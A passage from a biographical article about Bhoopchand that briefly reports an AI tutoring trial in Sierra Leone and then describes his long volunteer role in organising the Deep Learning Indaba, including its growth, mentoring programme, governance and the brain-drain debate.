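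Students who started out stronger gained more. The LearnLM Team estimates that a student who started one standard deviation above average would gain roughly 0.45, and a student who started equally far below average only about 0.06. The team acknowledges that this is the opposite of what it wants and suspects that motivation, reading and digital skills are the main barriers.

They also used another Gemini model to classify the conversations. It identified guiding questions in 76.4% of the tutor's messages and direct solutions in 2.1%. The feature therefore largely followed two principles that the 2024 team had drawn from interviews with six teachers and academics, which were to ask questions and to avoid giving away solutions too early. Because students shared devices, the team could not link any of this behaviour to an individual student's results.

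In June, Ghahramani (2026) announced the findings in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond*. Jurenka and Kunesch are among the trial's core contributors. Bhoopchand is not, but the team thanks him and more than 20 other colleagues for supporting the work.

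## His part in the Deep Learning Indaba, and his public views

Bhoopchand has worked on education in Africa for much longer as a volunteer. He has helped organise the Deep Learning Indaba since its second edition, in 2018, as a teacher, a general chair and now head of its operations committee. Most of his recorded opinions are about the Indaba.

### How the Indaba began

The idea for the Indaba came from a conversation at the end of 2016 between Shakir Mohamed and Ulrich Paquet, two South African researchers at DeepMind who were attending NIPS (now NeurIPS), a leading machine learning conference. Engelbrecht interviewed Paquet and another organiser, Stephan Gouws of Google, about what happened next for *The Deep Learning Indaba Report*. South Africans in the field had long wanted to bring a big international conference home, but Paquet objected that people "parachute in and out" of such events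 without investing in education. The group decided on a summer school instead. In February 2017 Mohamed asked Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, for funding, and Hassabis was supportive. Gouws suggested the name.

The organisers planned a small event. The first announcement, from Deep Learning Indaba (2017), offered master classes mainly to South Africans, with full support for 50 students. Paquet remembered a plan for 40, and Bhoopchand told DeepMind that "we expected 30 or so". About 750 people applied, and the organisers moved to the largest lecture hall they could find. Mohamed (2017), in *Strengthening African Machine Learning*, reported almost 300 participants from 22 African countries at the University of the Witwatersrand in Johannesburg in September 2017.

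The 2017 records don't show that Bhoopchand was one of the founders, although his "we" could suggest it. Mohamed names eight organisers (himself, Paquet, Gouws, Vukosi Marivate, Willie Brink, Nyalleng Moorosi, Benjamin Rosman and Richard Klein) and five advisers. Deep Learning Indaba's *Organising Committee* page lists the same 13 people, and Bhoopchand is not among them. His name doesn't appear in the 2017 *Programme* either. The programme doesn't list the leaders of the six coding sessions, so he may have helped with those, but there is no evidence that he did.

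Bhoopchand first appears in the list of organisers for 2018. *Together We Build African Artificial Intelligence* (Mohamed, Paquet and Moorosi, 2019) lists the original eight organisers and five new ones: Bhoopchand, Kathleen Siminyu, Muthoni Wanyoike, Daniela Massiceti and Herman Kamper. The organisers had said in November 2017 that they would announce a larger committee by the end of the year, so he may have joined around then. He is better described as an organiser since the 2018 edition than as a co-founder.

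### Growth since 2017

The Indaba has since moved around the continent. In 2018 it began supporting IndabaX, a programme of locally run events in individual African countries. The later figures below come from the Indaba's *Yebetumi* (2024), a press release it issued in 2025 and its *Urunana* (2026).

| Edition | Applications | Places or attendance | Countries with an IndabaX |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johannesburg, 2017 | About 750 | Almost 300 attended | None yet |
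| Stellenbosch, 2018 | 1,298 | 571 accepted | 13 |
| Accra, 2023 | 2,268 | Just under 800 attended | 36 |
| Dakar, 2024 | – | Over 700 attended | 47 |
| Kigali, 2025 | – | 988 attended in person | 47 |

More than 200 people also followed the 2025 event online. Women made up 28% of participants in 2018, 45% in 2023 and 40% in 2025. The IndabaX figures are harder to interpret because the organisation gives the same combined attendance, about 6,000, for 2023 and 2025, although the number of countries rose by 11.

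### Teaching and mentoring

Bhoopchand's first documented job at the Indaba was teaching people to code neural networks. In 2018 the Indaba scheduled him, Gouws and Paquet to run five two-hour practical sessions. The sessions covered the basics of machine learning, then simple layered networks, networks for images, networks for sequences and reinforcement learning. The last four each followed a lecture on the same subject, so participants could try a method soon after hearing about it.

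Sebastian Ruder, a language processing researcher who attended as a mentor, calls the practicals a highlight of the week in *Deep Learning Indaba 2018 edition* (2018) and credits Gouws and Bhoopchand with creating them. The practicals used notebooks, documents that mix explanations with code, which students could run in a web browser. Participants had found the 2017 practicals difficult, so the 2018 sessions had two tracks, one for more advanced students and one that went more slowly.

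He also taught mathematics on the opening day. The organisers split the participants into five parallel classes, which covered the same probability and calculus. The Deep Learning Indaba lists the other four teachers as Massiceti, Siminyu, Cynthia Mulenga and Kendi Muchungi.

Participants kept asking for mentors. Mohamed recommended more mentoring in 2017, and he and his colleagues wrote in their report on the 2018 Indaba that a long-term programme "remains elusive". Bhoopchand says he started the current mentorship programme during the pandemic to keep the community engaged, and the organisation says it began in 2020. Volunteers around the world give individual advice on CVs, scientific writing, presentations, interviews and career planning. By March 2024 the programme had made 467 matches with 200 mentors.

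In 2025 the mentoring programme had 135 pairs. Of these, 20 helped authors prepare papers and 54 supported teams in the ideathon, a competition for new machine learning projects. The programme has handled more than 1,100 applications since it began. Deep Learning Indaba describes most of the contact as short-term, so the programme only partly fills the gap that the organisers saw in 2018. The organisation reports that some mentees went on to publish papers or win scholarships, but without a comparison group it is hard to know how many would have done so anyway.

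Bhoopchand no longer seems to run the programme. The Deep Learning Indaba's 2023 committee list has Siobhan Mackenzie Hall as chair of the mentorship group, with Massiceti, Elan van Biljon and Farzana Lodhi as members.

### Running the 2023 Indaba

By 2022 Bhoopchand was on the Indaba's steering committee, and in 2023 he was one of three general chairs for the edition in Accra, Ghana. The others were Amal Rannen-Triki, a Tunisian colleague at Google DeepMind, and Delali Agbenyegah, a Ghanaian data scientist at Shopify, according to the Ghanaian newspaper B&FT. In his podcast interview with iAfrikan, Bhoopchand discusses how the chairs worked with the local organising committee.

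The general chairs led the event and oversaw 15 committees with around 50 core members in total. The chairs could make most decisions themselves but needed the trustees' approval for finances, contracts and legal matters. The organisation praised the "exemplary leadership" of all three chairs without saying who did what, so they share credit for the results with each other and many volunteers.

Much of the work was logistics. The Indaba charged students no registration fee and fed everyone three times a day. It also gave just over 200 travel grants and 500 accommodation grants, and volunteers booked the travel because some participants had no credit card or had never been abroad. Elizabeth Benson, who chaired the travel committee, had been doing this since 2019. The main costs were roughly $510,000, compared with about $118,000 for the entire first Indaba.

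That year, the Indaba introduced applications in French, translation of key sessions into French, an evening event where participants shared their traditional dress and culture, and a chance for researchers to submit short papers for review. But a visa for Ghana typically cost $150, and the university accommodation had trouble with hot water and noise. The internet connection was unreliable, as it had been in Johannesburg six years earlier.

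Bhoopchand also chaired the group responsible for Baobab, the Indaba's open-source application platform. The group included Massiceti, Amrit Purshotam and Shreya Pandit. This is probably the Indaba role closest to his day job, though it is unclear how much of the software he wrote. After the 2018 edition, the organisers concluded that they needed many more reviewers and a better tool for handling applications. In 2023 every application went through Baobab and received two independent reviews, for a total of more than 4,500 reviews.

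### His position in 2026

The Deep Learning Indaba's *2026 Organisers* page lists Bhoopchand as chair of the operations committee. Its other members are Rannen-Triki, Aya Salama, Bruno Ssekiwere, Emily Muller and Rim Allouche. He and Allouche also advise the communications committee, which Aldrin Ngorima chairs. Aisha Alaagib, Albert Njoroge Kahira and Chinazo Anebelundu were general chairs of the 2026 edition in Nigeria.

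Bhoopchand is not a trustee of the Deep Learning Indaba. According to its *About Us* page, a steering group leads the Indaba, while the trustees oversee its formal and legal affairs. That distinction has mattered more since 2023, when the organisation became a registered charity in England and Wales. Bhoopchand sat on its executive board that year, but only Mohamed, Paquet and Marivate had the title of trustee. The trustees in 2026 are Mohamed, Paquet, Siminyu, Muller and Ssekiwere. Muller and Ssekiwere are also on Bhoopchand's operations committee.

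### Isolated researchers

Bhoopchand thinks that what African AI researchers need most is connections with one another. In the DeepMind interview, he describes people working in isolation, some unaware that someone at a nearby institution was studying the same subject. INFORMS (2022) quotes him as saying the Indaba is about networking, building a community and "hatching the seeds for new projects and ideas for the future".

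For example, Jade Abbott and Laura Jane Martinus met at the Indaba and started a weekly reading group on language processing. They later built a system for translating between English and Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Their first paper about it went to a workshop at NeurIPS 2018.

Researchers didn't know about one another's work, but funding and promotion rules also discouraged them from collaborating. South African universities received money for each publication, divided equally among the institutions involved. The Council for Scientific and Industrial Research, a national research body, also divided the credit for a paper by its number of authors when it considered promotions. The Indaba can introduce researchers to each other, but it can't change what their employers reward. Its organisers wrote to the funding agencies about this, and Mohamed and colleagues reported in 2019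 that change was slow.

To show how things used to be, Bhoopchand says that in 2017 NeurIPS had no papers by African authors based at African institutions. He has the date slightly wrong. The organisers checked the accepted papers from the 2016 conference, and then from the ten years up to it, and found none with an author at a research institution in Africa. The 2016 papers had more than 1,000 authors at American institutions and more than 150 from the United Kingdom.

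Mohamed acknowledged that this was a simple measure, which left out rejected papers, other conferences and Africans working abroad. He also pointed out that such a gap can close. Indian institutions had no papers at the conference in 2006, but had about 20 authors a year by the time of his report.

The 2018 conference accepted two papers written entirely at African institutions, one at the University of the Witwatersrand and the other at Stellenbosch University. The organisers believed these were the first in the conference's main programme. The Indaba's organisers also credited the Indaba with helping to produce them, but its effect is hard to judge. Rosman was an author of one paper and Kamper of the other, and both were established researchers who helped to run the Indaba and might well have written the papers without it.

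### Who builds AI, and what it could do

Bhoopchand also argues that AI for everyone has to come from "a diverse set of voices", and that diversity at work leads to better results. He has acted on this at DeepMind, where he joined working groups on hiring and on including research engineers, mentored students on the company's scholarship programme, and led workshops on allyship, by which he means using a position of privilege to support people from marginalised groups.

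Mohamed made a similar argument in 2017. He cited software for predicting whether offenders would reoffend, which journalists had found to be biased against black people, and called a more diverse group of scientists "the first step" towards avoiding such systems. This is reasonable, since people who know a group well are more likely to notice when a system fails it, but they still need the means to fix it. *The State of Large Language Models for African Languages*, a 2025 study by Hussen and colleagues that Deep Learning Indaba summarises, found that current models supported only 42 of Africa's more than 2,000 languages. The main barriers included a shortage of data, the cost of training and the way models split up text. More African developers would help with some of these, especially by collecting data, but they would still have to pay for computing power.

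His biggest hope for AI is in medicine. He told DeepMind that conditions such as depression affect hundreds of millions of people, but that researchers have a limited understanding of their causes and few treatments. He hopes that general AI systems, working with human experts, will help explain and cure these illnesses in the "not too distant future". He didn't say how, and his own research has been on other subjects.

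He did not discuss AI risk, alignment or regulation in that interview, and he has no known public statements on them. He co-wrote a 2025 article in *Nature Africa* with six others, according to a reference list on Wikipedia.

### The brain-drain objection

A common worry about training programmes like the Indaba is that they prepare people to leave. Mohamed raised it after the first edition, fearing students would conclude that the best work happened in technology companies and that they had to leave Africa to succeed. Much of the money had come from abroad, with DeepMind as the largest sponsor, and many of the international speakers worked for technology companies. Several of the organisers could have given the same impression. Mohamed and Paquet worked for DeepMind in London and Gouws for Google there, and Bhoopchand had also moved from South Africa to London.

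The organisers responded by trying to make careers at home more visible. South African banks and universities were among the first Indaba's sponsors, and Mohamed recommended adding a careers fair with start-ups, charities and companies from other industries. In 2018 the organisers chose to use the sponsors' stands instead of holding a separate fair, and added a session on start-ups with founders and an investor. Mohamed's longer-term answer was to train enough people to give Africa a critical mass of expertise.

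That only works if enough of them stay. Relatively few of the 2017 applicants had gone on from a master's degree to a doctorate, and Mohamed was concerned about the shortage of supervisors. Each researcher who emigrates leaves one fewer potential supervisor, so a programme could train more people each year and still not build the intended expertise.

Large technology companies still sponsor the Indaba. They included Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft's AI for Good Lab and OpenAI in 2024, and Google Research and Google DeepMind in 2025, according to Google Research's *Google at Deep Learning Indaba 2025* (2025). People can sometimes work for such companies without leaving Africa. At the 2018 Indaba, Google held an event where participants could meet researchers from its new laboratory in Ghana.

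When Bhoopchand describes what Indaba alumni have achieved, he counts jobs at top technology companies as successes alongside new start-ups and grassroots AI projects in Africa. His own career supports this view to some extent, since he went abroad and has spent years working for the Indaba. Mohamed and Paquet have done the same. But all three stayed involved, so they are poor evidence about emigrants in general.

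Others have seen the Indaba as a remedy for brain drain. Viorica Patraucean and Razvan Pascanu started a machine learning summer school in Eastern Europe because they worried about emigration from their home country, Romania, and they credited the first Indaba with showing that the idea could work. In Africa, several research communities have grown out of Indaba workshops, including Masakhane, which works on African languages, and SisonkeBiotik, which works on health. These communities give researchers a reason to stay by providing colleagues and projects on the continent.

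The number who stay is unknown. In its report on the 2025 edition, the organisation acknowledged that it had not systematically collected evidence about its long-term effect on careers. It now plans to survey alumni straight after the event and again after six and twelve months. The career measures it lists include seniority, decision-making roles and publications, but not the country where people work, which would be the most useful measure here.
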